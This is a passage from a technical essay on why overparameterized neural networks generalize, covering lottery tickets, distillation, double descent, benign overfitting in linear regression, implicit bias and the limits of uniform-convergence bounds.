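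The law may not explain why practitioners use large networks, because its strongest form depends on the distribution of inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of order √(n/W) for arbitrary distributions, without the factor k, so a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for some data. However, *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work extended the law from squared error to the losses commonly used for classification.

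The law also applies only to functions that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that it doesn't apply if training stops once the loss reaches the noise level, and that experiments have confirmed that early stopping improves robustness. Language models don't interpolate their training corpora. The law rules out smooth interpolation by a small network, but it doesn't guarantee that a large one trained with SGD will interpolate smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between smoothness and accuracy on new data "a fantastic open problem".

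### Smaller networks that perform as well

Pruning can remove a large share of a trained network's weights, and the remaining network often performs about as well, according to *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026). This suggests that the accuracy of large networks often doesn't depend on representing functions that smaller networks can't.

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin asked in 2019 whether the small network left after pruning could have been trained on its own. They trained a dense network, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and trained again. Their lottery ticket hypothesis, as stated in *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), is that a randomly initialized dense network contains a subnetwork that, trained alone from its original random values, can match the full network's test accuracy in at most as many steps. The claim does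 not cover the same subnetwork with fresh random weights.

A stronger version of the hypothesis is that good subnetworks exist before any training. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* cites a 2020 proof of this version. To contain a close approximation of a target network, a random network needs more weights than the target by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the target's dimensions and the required precision.

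These results suggest that a large network is useful because it contains many candidate subnetworks, a few of which have good initial weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) compares training in such cases to identifying an existing subnetwork rather than searching an exponentially large space. This explanation does not contradict the NP-hardness results, because small networks are still hard to train in the worst case. It remains a hypothesis, and the evidence depends on the architecture, data set and pruning method.

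Lottery tickets have not made large networks unnecessary, because finding one requires training the full network first, often several times. In larger networks, the procedure works reliably only if it resets the weights to their values from an early epoch rather than to their initial random values. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that, despite considerable effort, nobody has found a practical way to identify winning tickets before training.

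Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one, gives stronger evidence. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a single 300-million-parameter model was trained from scratch on the original 200 million tokens mixed with new text generated by the ensemble of eight models. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained in the ordinary way, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. This loss was also lower than the 3.43 predicted for an ordinary model of unlimited size. A network of 300 million parameters could therefore represent a much better function than ordinary training found.

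Distillation did not need a larger teacher. A single 300-million-parameter teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student of the same size with a loss of 3.44 when the student trained on both the original text and generated text. With generated text alone, the student's loss was 4.07, higher than the teacher's.

Ensembles are another test of whether capacity matters. Ten models can compute the same functions whether engineers train them independently or jointly as one large network. In early experiments, however, joint training reduced the loss by only 0.02 compared with a single model, far less than independent training did. The hypothesis class was the same, so the difference must come from the training procedure. One explanation is that text contains several kinds of useful clues, and each independently trained model learns a different selection of them.

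Other benefits do depend on the final size. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a distilled network needs almost as many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly as one trained directly, so distillation does little to relax the size requirement in their law. Distillation can also take a lot of computation. The student of the eight-model ensemble processed 33 billion tokens to get the best results from 200 million real ones.

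These smaller networks do not meet VC theory's requirement either. The distilled model still has 1.5 parameters for every real token. Counting only the remaining weights overstates the benefit of pruning, because the training data determine which weights remain, so the hypothesis class must include every possible choice. If engineers could remove 90% of ResNet-50's 25 million weights without losing accuracy and store the rest in 4 bits each, the remaining weights would take 10 million bits, and recording which ones they are would take another 11.7 million. The function-counting formula applied earlier to DeepSeek-V4-Pro would then give a bound of 2.4 on the generalization gap for ImageNet's 1.28 million images, down from 5.2 but still vacuous.

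## How can a network generalize when VC theory promises nothing?

A learner without a VC guarantee can still do well on a particular distribution if it tends to choose a function that suits the data from the many that fit the training set. This tendency is its inductive bias. Explaining why a network generalizes requires identifying the bias and showing that it matches the data. In linear regression, one can do both exactly.

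### Minimum-norm regression

Suppose each example has a vector x of p features, and its output is β·x plus random noise of variance σ². The learner estimates the unknown coefficients β by looking for a vector b with low squared error on n training examples. There is normally one best estimate if p is less than n, but if p is greater than n, infinitely many estimates fit the training set exactly. The usual choice is then the shortest vector, called the minimum-norm solution.

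Gradient descent converges to the shortest interpolating solution without being programmed to if it starts from b = 0, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) explain in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to b, so b stays in the n-dimensional space those inputs span. The shortest interpolating solution is the only one in that space.

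Now suppose the features are isotropic, meaning that the inputs vary equally in every direction, and normally distributed. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact expected error for any n and p. Without the noise in the new output itself, which no learner can predict, the excess error is

σ²·p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2, and

‖β‖²·(1 − n/p) + σ²·n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2,

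where ‖β‖ is the length of β. For p between n − 1 and n + 1 it is infinite. The table shows some values for n = 100, σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 5. A learner that ignores the data and always predicts zero has an excess error of 5.

| Features (p) | Error from lost signal | Error from fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 0.45 | 11.1 | 11.6 |
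| 1,000 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

With 1,000 features, fitting the noise does little harm. An input with p features has a squared length of about p, so b can fit a noise value e in one example by moving a squared distance of e²/p along that example's input. The 100 inputs are nearly perpendicular, so these movements barely affect each other, and their squared distances add up to about nσ²/p = 0.1. When p is close to n, some inputs are nearly combinations of others, and fitting their noise values requires very large coefficients.

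The signal is diluted in the same way. The estimate lies in the space spanned by the 100 training inputs, and on average that space contains a fraction n/p of the squared length of β. With 1,000 features, the learner recovers 10% of the signal. A bias toward short vectors shrinks all directions alike, and isotropic features give no information about which directions matter. The lowest error above the threshold is about 3.5, at around 180 features, which is still more than three times the error with 50. Hastie and colleagues also show that, for isotropic features, ridge regression, which penalizes long vectors and doesn't fit the training set exactly, has lower error than interpolation at every ratio of p to n if the penalty is well chosen.

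Each row of that table is a different problem, because every feature carries some of the signal. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also studied a fixed problem with 100 relevant features and 40 examples, in which the learner uses p of the features chosen at random. With ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, their formula gives an excess error of 1 with no features, 1.7 with 20, about 26 with 38, and 0.63 with all 100, so the largest model is the best. If instead the squared coefficients fall off as 1/j² and an expert can rank the features by importance, the 14 most important features give an excess error of 0.08, so using every feature is best only when nobody knows which ones to leave out.

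### When fitting noise is harmless

Interpolation can work much better when the inputs vary a lot in a few directions that matter and a little in a great many that don't. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determined when this happens. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two quantities describe the directions that remain after the first k:

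r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If all the remaining directions have the same variance, both quantities equal their number, and if the variances are uneven, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Noise in the training outputs then adds an expected error of order

σ²·(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

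The term k*/n is the error that noise would cause in ordinary regression on the k* leading directions, and n/R_{k*} is the error from fitting the rest of the noise with the other directions. Overfitting is benign, meaning that the excess error goes to zero as n grows, if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n all go to zero. The number of leading directions must be small compared with n, and there must be many more than n other directions, with variances similar to one another. The condition on r₀ limits the error in estimating the signal by keeping the total variance small compared with n times the largest variance.

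Suppose we have 1,000 examples with 5 strong features of variance 1 and 100,000 weak features of variance 0.0001, and only the strong features affect the output. Then r₀ is 15, k* is 5 and R₅ is 100,000. Leaving out constants, the noise adds (5/1,000 + 1,000/100,000)σ² = 0.015σ² to the expected test error of the interpolating solution. It would add about 0.005σ² if we used regression on the five strong features alone, so fitting all the noise in the training set increases the error by about 1% of the noise variance.

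The weak features of each training example form a vector that is nearly perpendicular to every other example's vector. The minimum-norm solution fits each example's noise with a multiple of that example's vector. A new input's vector is nearly perpendicular to all of these, so the fitted noise barely affects its prediction. The weak features also act like a ridge penalty on the strong ones, equal to the weak features' total variance of 10. With 1,000 examples, this penalty shrinks the strong coefficients by only about 1%.

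Overparameterization is necessary in this setting because only a surplus of unimportant directions can absorb the label noise. If k* is more than a certain fraction of n, the excess error is always at least a fixed share of σ². For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions whose variances fall as 1/(k^α·ln^β(k + 1)), Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. With finitely many directions, overfitting can be benign for a much wider range of variances. The variances may even fall quickly, provided that the inputs also have a little equal noise in every direction and the number of directions grows faster than n.

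These results may carry over to very wide networks that train like kernel machines. But the results are for regression on fixed features, and practical networks learn their features from the data.

### Double descent

As the number of parameters p grows past the number of examples n, the test error in regression peaks and then falls again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) named this pattern double descent and argued that it is general. The pattern had appeared in the literature since at least 1989, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Robert Duin with the first such curves on real data, for a linear classifier.

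Belkin and colleagues trained models on 10,000 MNIST digits using random Fourier features, which are fixed, randomly chosen waves in the pixel values. They trained only the output weights, and when several settings fitted equally well, they took the one with the smallest norm. As they added features, test error followed the classical U, falling and then rising to a peak at exactly 10,000 features, where the model had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U, and it was lowest for the kernel machine that corresponds to infinitely many features.

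The norm of the weights also peaked at 10,000 features and then fell. Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent by arguing that a larger class contains more functions that fit the data, and that some of them are smoother than any that fit in a smaller class. They illustrate this by fitting ten data points with a single input variable, using random ReLU features. After scaling for the number of features, the norm of the weights is about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the larger model's curve is visibly smoother.

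They found the same shape, averaged over five runs, for fully connected networks with one hidden layer trained by SGD on 4,000 MNIST digits for up to 6,000 epochs. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units, which matches 4,000 examples times ten target outputs each, one per category. The peak is narrow, and early stopping hides it, so researchers could easily have missed it.

Belkin and colleagues used the same rule to estimate that fitting ImageNet may take about a billion parameters, which would put many image classifiers on the classical side of the peak. But the rule is for matching every output exactly. Inception V3 has far fewer than a billion weights, yet its top prediction matched 95% of random ImageNet labels.

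Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tested modern architectures in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). In one experiment they replaced 15% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths for 4,000 epochs. As width increased, test error fell, rose around the width at which the network could barely fit the training set, and fell again up to the standard width of 64. For some networks, test error followed the same pattern as training went on.

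"Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error. The paper conjectures that test error peaks when this complexity is about n, the number of training examples. Training longer raises the complexity, so training time can affect test error the way model size does.

More data can therefore make a model worse by moving the peak toward it. Nakkiran and colleagues found cases in which quadrupling the training set raised the test error. In the regression formula with 100 isotropic features, ‖β‖² = 5 and σ² = 1, going from 50 to 90 examples likewise raises the excess error from 3.5 to 10.5.

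Engineers rarely see the double descent peak in test error. OpenAI's research summary *Deep double descent* reports it for models trained without early stopping or regularization. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally show no double descent, perhaps because those models are trained with early stopping or regularization. The peak is avoidable, and the more important finding for overparameterized learning is that test error can keep falling beyond it.

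### Counting effective parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argued in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that double descent seems to contradict the classical curve only because researchers plot error against the wrong number. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression.

The tree experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits. Belkin and colleagues had increased the number of leaves in a single tree until it had one leaf per example and couldn't grow any further, then averaged more and more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the two numbers separately. Error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as they added leaves with the number of trees fixed, but only fell as they added trees with the number of leaves fixed. The peak came from joining the two curves, and switching from leaves to trees at a different point moved or removed it.

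A similar but less obvious switch occurs in linear regression. Once p exceeds n, the minimum-norm solution is identical to ordinary regression on n new features, the principal components of the original ones. Adding more features improves these components, but the model still fits only n coefficients. Curth and colleagues produced curves with several peaks, some well past p = n, by changing the order in which they added components and surplus features.

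They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. In all these methods, the prediction for an input x is a weighted sum of the training outputs, s₁(x)·y₁ + … + sₙ(x)·yₙ. The effective number of parameters is n times the average, over a set of inputs, of

s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)².

For example, a method that averages the outputs of the 10 nearest examples gives each a weight of 1/10. The squared weights sum to 1/10, and multiplying by 1,000 training examples gives 100 effective parameters. For ordinary linear regression with p coefficients, the same formula gives exactly p on the training inputs.

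The count follows a different pattern on new inputs. In the regression problem with 100 examples and isotropic features, the expected count is 102 for 50 features, 1,000 for 90, 1,111 for 110, and only 11 for 1,000. The largest model averages over the training examples so heavily that it acts like a small one. In all three of their experiments, Curth and colleagues found that plotting test error against this count turned the double descent curve back into a U-shaped one.

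The effective number of parameters depends partly on the error it is used to explain. For linear regression, the effective number on new inputs equals the error from fitted noise multiplied by n/σ², so a model with a high count has a high error from noise by definition. The count still shows that a model with many parameters can behave simply, but it doesn't explain why training arrives at a function with a low count.

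Curth and colleagues did not study deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applied the same measure to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that larger networks did not necessarily learn more complex functions for new inputs. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) uses another measure, effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in weight space that the training data determine. Among both linear models and deep networks with near-zero training loss, this number closely tracked test performance. Curth and colleagues dispute the linear result, arguing that a count of this kind does not fall in linear regression once p exceeds n.

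### Does the bias come from the optimizer?

In linear regression, the bias toward short vectors comes from the algorithm. The hypothesis class contains every interpolating solution, and gradient descent started from zero converges to the shortest one. Many researchers look for a similar effect in deep networks.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved a version for classification in 2018, for linear rules trained with the logistic loss on examples that some linear rule can separate perfectly. Let m be an example's margin, the model's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is never zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights even after every example is classified correctly. For large m, an example's influence on the next step is roughly proportional to e^(−m), so an example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times the influence of one with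 a margin of 10. The boundary therefore depends more and more on the examples closest to it, and its direction converges to the one that maximizes the distance to the closest examples.

Convergence is very slow, with an error that shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps. This may be one reason test error can improve long after training error reaches zero. Bartlett's 1996 guarantee requires large margins combined with small weights.

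Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the margin result to a broad family of deep networks. But the theorems depend on the loss function and the architecture, and no single measure of simplicity is known to cover practical training. The 2022 survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* calls characterizing such a measure "a challenging puzzle".

### Or from the architecture?

Another possibility is that simple functions take up more of the weight space, so almost any method of finding weights that fit the data tends to return a simple function. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks with random weights are far more likely to compute some functions than others, and that the likelier functions tend to be simple.

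Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed the optimizer altogether. Their learner draws a network uniformly at random from all those that fit the training set to within a small tolerance τ, with every weight between −M and M. Nobody could run this procedure on a large network, but it has no preference of its own among the weight settings that fit. In their notation, W is the width of the large network, not its number of weights, and D is its depth. They assume that a smaller network of width w and depth d computes the true function to within τ/2. With high probability, the randomly drawn network is then off by more than τ on a share of new inputs of at most order

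wdWD/n,

up to logarithmic factors. The proof compares two volumes of weight space:

1. Place the small network inside the large one, and give the remaining units strongly negative thresholds so that they always output zero. The weights leading out of these inactive units then have no effect and can take any value.
2. Only about wWD of the roughly W²D weights have to lie in a narrow range. The volume of such settings, as a share of the whole weight space, is therefore about q^(−wWD), where q measures how narrow the ranges are.
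3. A fixed weight setting that errs on more than a share t of new inputs fits all n training examples with probability at most e^(−tn). This is the same step as in the sample-size calculation for a finite class.
4. Bad settings are therefore rare among those that fit the data once tn is larger than wWD·ln q. The logarithm of q grows with d, which gives the rate.

For a large network of width W = 1,000 and depth D = 30 and a small one of width w = 10 and depth d = 3, the product wdWD is 900,000. The large network has about 30 million weights, and its VC dimension is about 900 million by the formula for ReLU networks, weights times layers, ignoring the logarithmic factor. With all constants set to one, reaching 10% error would take 9 billion examples under the VC rate but 9 million under the rate of Madhow and Wang, which is fewer than the number of weights in the large network.

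The full theorem requires many more examples in practice. For inputs of 784 pixels, with pixels and weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the factor d = 3 becomes about 99. That raises the required number of examples from 9 million to about 300 million, not counting a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. The theorem is more informative about how the error scales. The required n depends on the size of the smallest network that explains the data, and the learner doesn't need to know that size.

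This doesn't contradict the lower bounds based on shattered sets. No small network explains random labels, so in that case the theorem promises nothing.

Gon Buzaglo and colleagues had proved a result of this kind in 2024 for noiseless labels and weights restricted to a finite set of values. Under that restriction, a large network can contain exact copies of the small one, and it is enough to count them. With continuous weights, exact copies have zero volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that the small network still works when its weights change slightly. This requirement introduces the factor d.

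The result also allows for m corrupted labels, which raises the rate to order W(wD + m)d/n. The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network so that it fits the corrupted examples too. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at about W times that share as n grows. For a network of width 1,000, the bound is vacuous if more than one label in a thousand is wrong.

Experiments indicate that the optimizer also matters. In a 2024 paper, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein used small training sets to compare networks trained by SGD with randomly drawn networks that also fit the training data. Wider networks generalized better when trained by SGD but not when drawn at random, and deeper networks generalized worse in both cases. Madhow and Wang also cite work showing that gradient methods can outperform random sampling in matrix factorization, a simpler learning problem.

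These results are consistent if the architecture makes good solutions common and the optimizer accounts for the improvement with width. Madhow and Wang's bound rises in proportion to W, so it can explain why an oversized network does limited harm, but not why wider networks are often better. It is still unclear how far results on small networks and small training sets apply to current models.

### Soft preferences

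Wilson sees no need for a new theory and attributes good generalization to a soft inductive bias, which keeps every function available but favors some over others. Engineers traditionally avoided overfitting by restricting the hypothesis class, for example by fitting a straight line rather than a high-degree polynomial, but Wilson recommends a soft bias instead.

The main example is again a polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher powers, such as

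γ·w₁² + γ²·w₂² + γ³·w₃² + …, with γ greater than 1.

If the data lie on a line, the straight-line fit has the lowest penalty. If the data have a more complicated shape, the model uses higher-degree terms as needed. Wilson compared a degree-2 polynomial, an ordinary degree-15 polynomial and a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty on three regression problems, with training sets of various sizes. The penalized polynomial did as well as the others or better in every case.

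A soft bias can also replace a constraint in the architecture. Networks that predict the properties of molecules often have a built-in rule that rotating a molecule doesn't change its properties. Wilson cites experiments in which a preference for this symmetry worked as well as the rule, and much better when the data had the symmetry only approximately or not at all. Trained vision transformers can even respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks, whose built-in consistency is imperfect in practice.

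On this view, overparameterization itself introduces a soft bias, since larger networks contain a greater number of simple solutions that fit the data. According to Wilson, the PAC-Bayes bounds mentioned earlier already cover learners with a soft bias.

Wilson makes a good case that overparameterization and good generalization are compatible. The polynomial example is convincing partly because its bias is stated explicitly. For a deep network, researchers must infer the bias from the architecture, the optimizer and the data. That inference is incomplete, as the disagreement over the roles of SGD and the architecture shows. A soft bias also has to suit the problem. Minimum-norm regression has a soft bias, but it loses 90% of the signal with 1,000 isotropic features.

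### When the bias doesn't help

Overfitting to noise is often harmful, even in networks that generalize. Suppose 10% of the labels in a yes-or-no problem are wrong, and a learner copies the label of the nearest training example. It fits the training set perfectly but gets about 10% of new inputs wrong, however many examples it has, because one neighbor in ten has a wrong label. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, and Madhow and Wang cite experiments in which it is the typical result for interpolating models trained on noisy data. The damage is much greater near the peak of double descent. In the regression problem with 110 features, the excess error is more than 11 times the variance of the noise.

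Good test performance also doesn't determine how a network behaves on a different distribution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test set, but their accuracies varied much more on images with added distortions, such as pixelation or changed contrast. Medical imaging models with equal test scores also differed on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

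The regression example with 100,000 weak features shows how this can happen. The coefficients on those features store the noise of the training set, which does little harm because the features hardly vary. Suppose the features' variance rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 after training, perhaps because a new instrument is less precise. The error from the stored noise then rises a hundredfold, from 0.01σ² to σ². Two models trained on different samples would have stored different noise. They would score equally well on the original distribution but disagree on the new one, and no test on the original distribution could show which to trust.

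## Can other guarantees replace the VC guarantee?

An inductive bias may explain why a trained network does well, but a user also wants an upper bound on its error. The VC guarantee computes one from d and n alone, and this bound is vacuous for deep networks. The random-label experiments ruled out every other formula that gives the same value for true and random labels, so a useful bound must depend on something that differs between the two cases.

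Some of that information is available once training ends. Gastpar and colleagues write the usual kind of bound as

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + C(f, S),

where S is the training set, f is the function that training produced, and C is a measure of complexity. The inequality must hold with high probability for every algorithm and every distribution. A bound can also depend on the algorithm, for example through the step size of SGD, or on the distribution, for example by assuming Gaussian inputs. Anyone who has the network and its training set can calculate C(f, S), but assumptions about the distribution are much harder to check.

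### Norms, margins and sharpness

The simplest measures use the size of the weights, such as the sum of their squares,

w₁² + w₂² + … + w_W²,

which is the quantity that weight decay penalizes. If training keeps it small, a bound needs to cover only the functions in H that have small weights.

Margin bounds also take into account how clearly the network separates the training examples. For a linear rule with weight vector w and inputs of length at most B, a typical one is

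L(f) ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + c·B·‖w‖/(γ√n),

where c is a constant. Multiplying every weight by ten changes nothing, because the margins also grow tenfold. For a deep network with l layers of width h, Behnam Neyshabur, Srinadh Bhojanapalli and Nathan Srebro replaced the last term in 2018 with one of order

(B·l·√h / (γ√n)) · s₁·s₂·…·s_l · Δ.

Here s_k is the largest factor by which layer k can stretch its input, and Δ measures how far the weights have moved from their random starting values, relative to the s_k. The product of the s_k limits how much a change in the input can change the output. It also makes the bound grow exponentially with depth, since ten layers that can each double the length of their input contribute a factor of 1,024.

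Sharpness measures how sensitive the training error is to changes in the weights. A common version is

1/σ²,

where σ is the largest amount of random noise that one can add to every weight while keeping the average training error below 5%. Weights that tolerate a lot of noise need few digits, so they contain little information about the training set. An objection is that the same function can have different sharpness, because rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can leave the function unchanged but alter how much noise each weight tolerates.

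### Ten thousand networks

Most of these bounds are vacuous for practical networks, but their complexity measures might still predict which of two networks generalizes better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 measures for this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and optimizer. Repeated runs and a second data set, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at the same training loss, because otherwise differences in the loss would have predicted the generalization gap.

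They then calculated a rank correlation for each measure, which is 1 if the measure puts the networks in the same order as their generalization gaps, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. But a measure can score well for the wrong reason. Depth had a large effect on the gap, so a measure that ordered networks by depth alone, and at random within each depth, would score 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the correlations over the seven settings, which gives the depth measure a score of 0.11.

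| Measure | Correlation over all networks | Average when one setting changes |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound based on stretch factors | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Noise in the gradient at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
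| Sharpness bound, worst-case noise | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sharpness, noise scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random error of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The bound based on stretch factors put about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. Deeper networks usually had smaller gaps, but this bound, the VC dimension and the number of parameters all grow with depth. More dropout also usually reduced the gap but increased the norms. The path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along every path from input to output and adds up the products, was the only norm to correlate positively with the gap for all seven settings.

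Sharpness did best, particularly when the noise was proportional to the size of each weight. That version put about 74% of pairs in the right order, and when one setting changed at a time, it did slightly better than the true gap plus a small random error. But this measure is not a generalization bound, and when Jiang and colleagues put the scaled noise into one, the result was no better than the original bounds. The experiment also covers only fairly small convolutional networks for image classification.

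### Bounds that grow with the training set

A good bound should fall as n grows, as test error does. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several well-known bounds rise instead. They trained a network with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using SGD on one example at a time, until it classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as 1/n^0.43. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the stretch factors grew in proportion to n.

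The bounds divide by √n, but these increases outweigh this, so the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of 2.7 while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8. Measuring distance from a better reference point than the starting weights would not help, because the distance between two networks trained from the same start on different samples also grew with n. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

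Nagarajan and Kolter argued that the problem lies in uniform convergence, the method behind all these bounds. To show this, they constructed a linear classification problem that gradient descent solves easily. Each input has one useful coordinate, equal to 2y/√n, where y is the label, +1 or −1. (Their version allows several.) The other p coordinates are Gaussian noise, each with variance 32/p, so the squared length of the noise is about 32. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step, which adds each training input times its label to the weights.

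Take n = 1,000 and p = 1,000,000. After training, the useful coordinate has a weight of 2√n and contributes 2√n·2y/√n = 4y to the output. The weights on the noise coordinates are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The output multiplied by the correct label is then as follows:

- For a training example, it is about 4 + 32 = 36, because the example's own noise vector is part of the weights.
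- For a new example, it is about 4, give or take 1, because new noise is nearly perpendicular to the old noise. The rule errs on about 4 new examples in 100,000.
- For a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, it is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the answer is wrong.

Reversing all the noise in the training set S gives another data set, S′, and the rule gets every example in S′ wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely as S to be the training set.

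A uniform convergence bound is allowed to fail on a share δ of training sets. To make the bound as tight as possible, Nagarajan and Kolter restricted the class to the functions that the algorithm returns on the remaining training sets. Since S and S′ have the same distribution, both are among those remaining sets with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is at least one half when δ is at most 1/4, as they assumed. At least one function in the class therefore has almost no population loss but a loss of 100% on one of the remaining training sets. Even the best uniform convergence bound on the gap between training and population loss is then close to 1, although the true gap is close to 0.

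The margin bound also fails, but less badly. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length 5.7 and the margins are about 36. With c set to one, the bound is 5.7 × 6√n / (36√n), or about 0.94, and more data doesn't reduce it because the √n factors cancel.

The same happened with a real network. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on up to about 65,000 examples. Test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified all of them, even though the moved points have the same distribution as a fresh training set. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny distortions near the training points. These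 distortions rarely affect new inputs, but a uniform bound has to allow for them.

Their theorem covers two-sided bounds, which limit how far training loss can be from population loss in either direction. Nearly all existing techniques give such bounds. The theorem leaves open whether one-sided bounds could work and doesn't cover training with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

### Two ways to rescue uniform convergence

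The linear example contains a loophole. The rule fits S perfectly, and the trouble comes from S′, which it doesn't fit. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, made use of this by requiring uniform convergence only for functions with zero training error. Textbook proofs for the realizable case have long done the same. Koehler and colleagues proved that it also works for linear regression with noisy outputs, provided that the inputs are Gaussian. With high probability, every weight vector of length at most B that fits the training set exactly has a population loss of at most about

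B²·T/n,

where T is the total variance of the inputs, or equivalently their average squared length.

Fitting more noisy examples takes longer weight vectors, so B grows with n here too. But it grows at just the right rate. If directions with total variance T absorb the noise, the shortest interpolating vector has a length of at most about ‖β‖ + σ√(n/T), where β is the vector of true coefficients and σ² is the noise variance. Inserting this for B gives

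(σ + ‖β‖·√(T/n))²,

which approaches σ², the lowest loss that any learner can reach, if T is small compared with n.

In the earlier example with 5 strong features and 100,000 weak ones, T is 10 if the strong features are left out, which Koehler and colleagues allow for a few strong directions. With n = 1,000, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 1, the formula gives 1.21, while the actual loss is about 1.02. The 1.21 omits correction factors that disappear as the problem grows but can be large at this size. The constant in front of the formula also has to be exactly one. With an extra factor of two, the bound would never fall below 2σ² however much data there is, so we could never use it to show that fitting the noise is harmless.

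Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided version but apply it to a different function. They choose a surrogate g that behaves like the learned function f on new data but depends less on the details of the training set. The generalization gap of f is then the sum of three parts:

[L(f) − L(g)] + [L(g) − L̂(g)] + [L̂(g) − L̂(f)].

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle part, the surrogate's gap. The other two parts compare f with g, one on new data and the other on the training set.

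Their main example resembles the construction with reversed noise. Inputs are strings of 100 bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learner is correct on every input except the opposites of its training inputs, which have every bit flipped. With 1,000 examples there are at most 1,000 such opposites among the 2^100 inputs, so the loss is practically zero. The opposites are just as likely as the originals to be drawn as a training set, and the learner gets them all wrong, so uniform convergence fails again.

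The surrogate keeps only the last 80 bits of each training input and draws the first 20 at random for each prediction. Its population loss is as small as before, but now it almost never errs on the opposite of a training input, because it would have to draw the right 20 bits by chance. The formula of Negrea and colleagues then gives a bound of 1.4% on the original learner's expected loss. If the surrogate draws 30 bits at random instead of 20, the bound falls to about 0.001%.

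For minimum-norm regression, the surrogate is the shortest vector that fits the training outputs with their noise removed. Nobody could calculate it from real data, but a proof that uses it recovers the result of Bartlett and colleagues on benign overfitting. In both cases, researchers had to understand the learner well enough to choose a suitable surrogate. None is known for an ordinary image classifier.

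### When no estimator can be accurate

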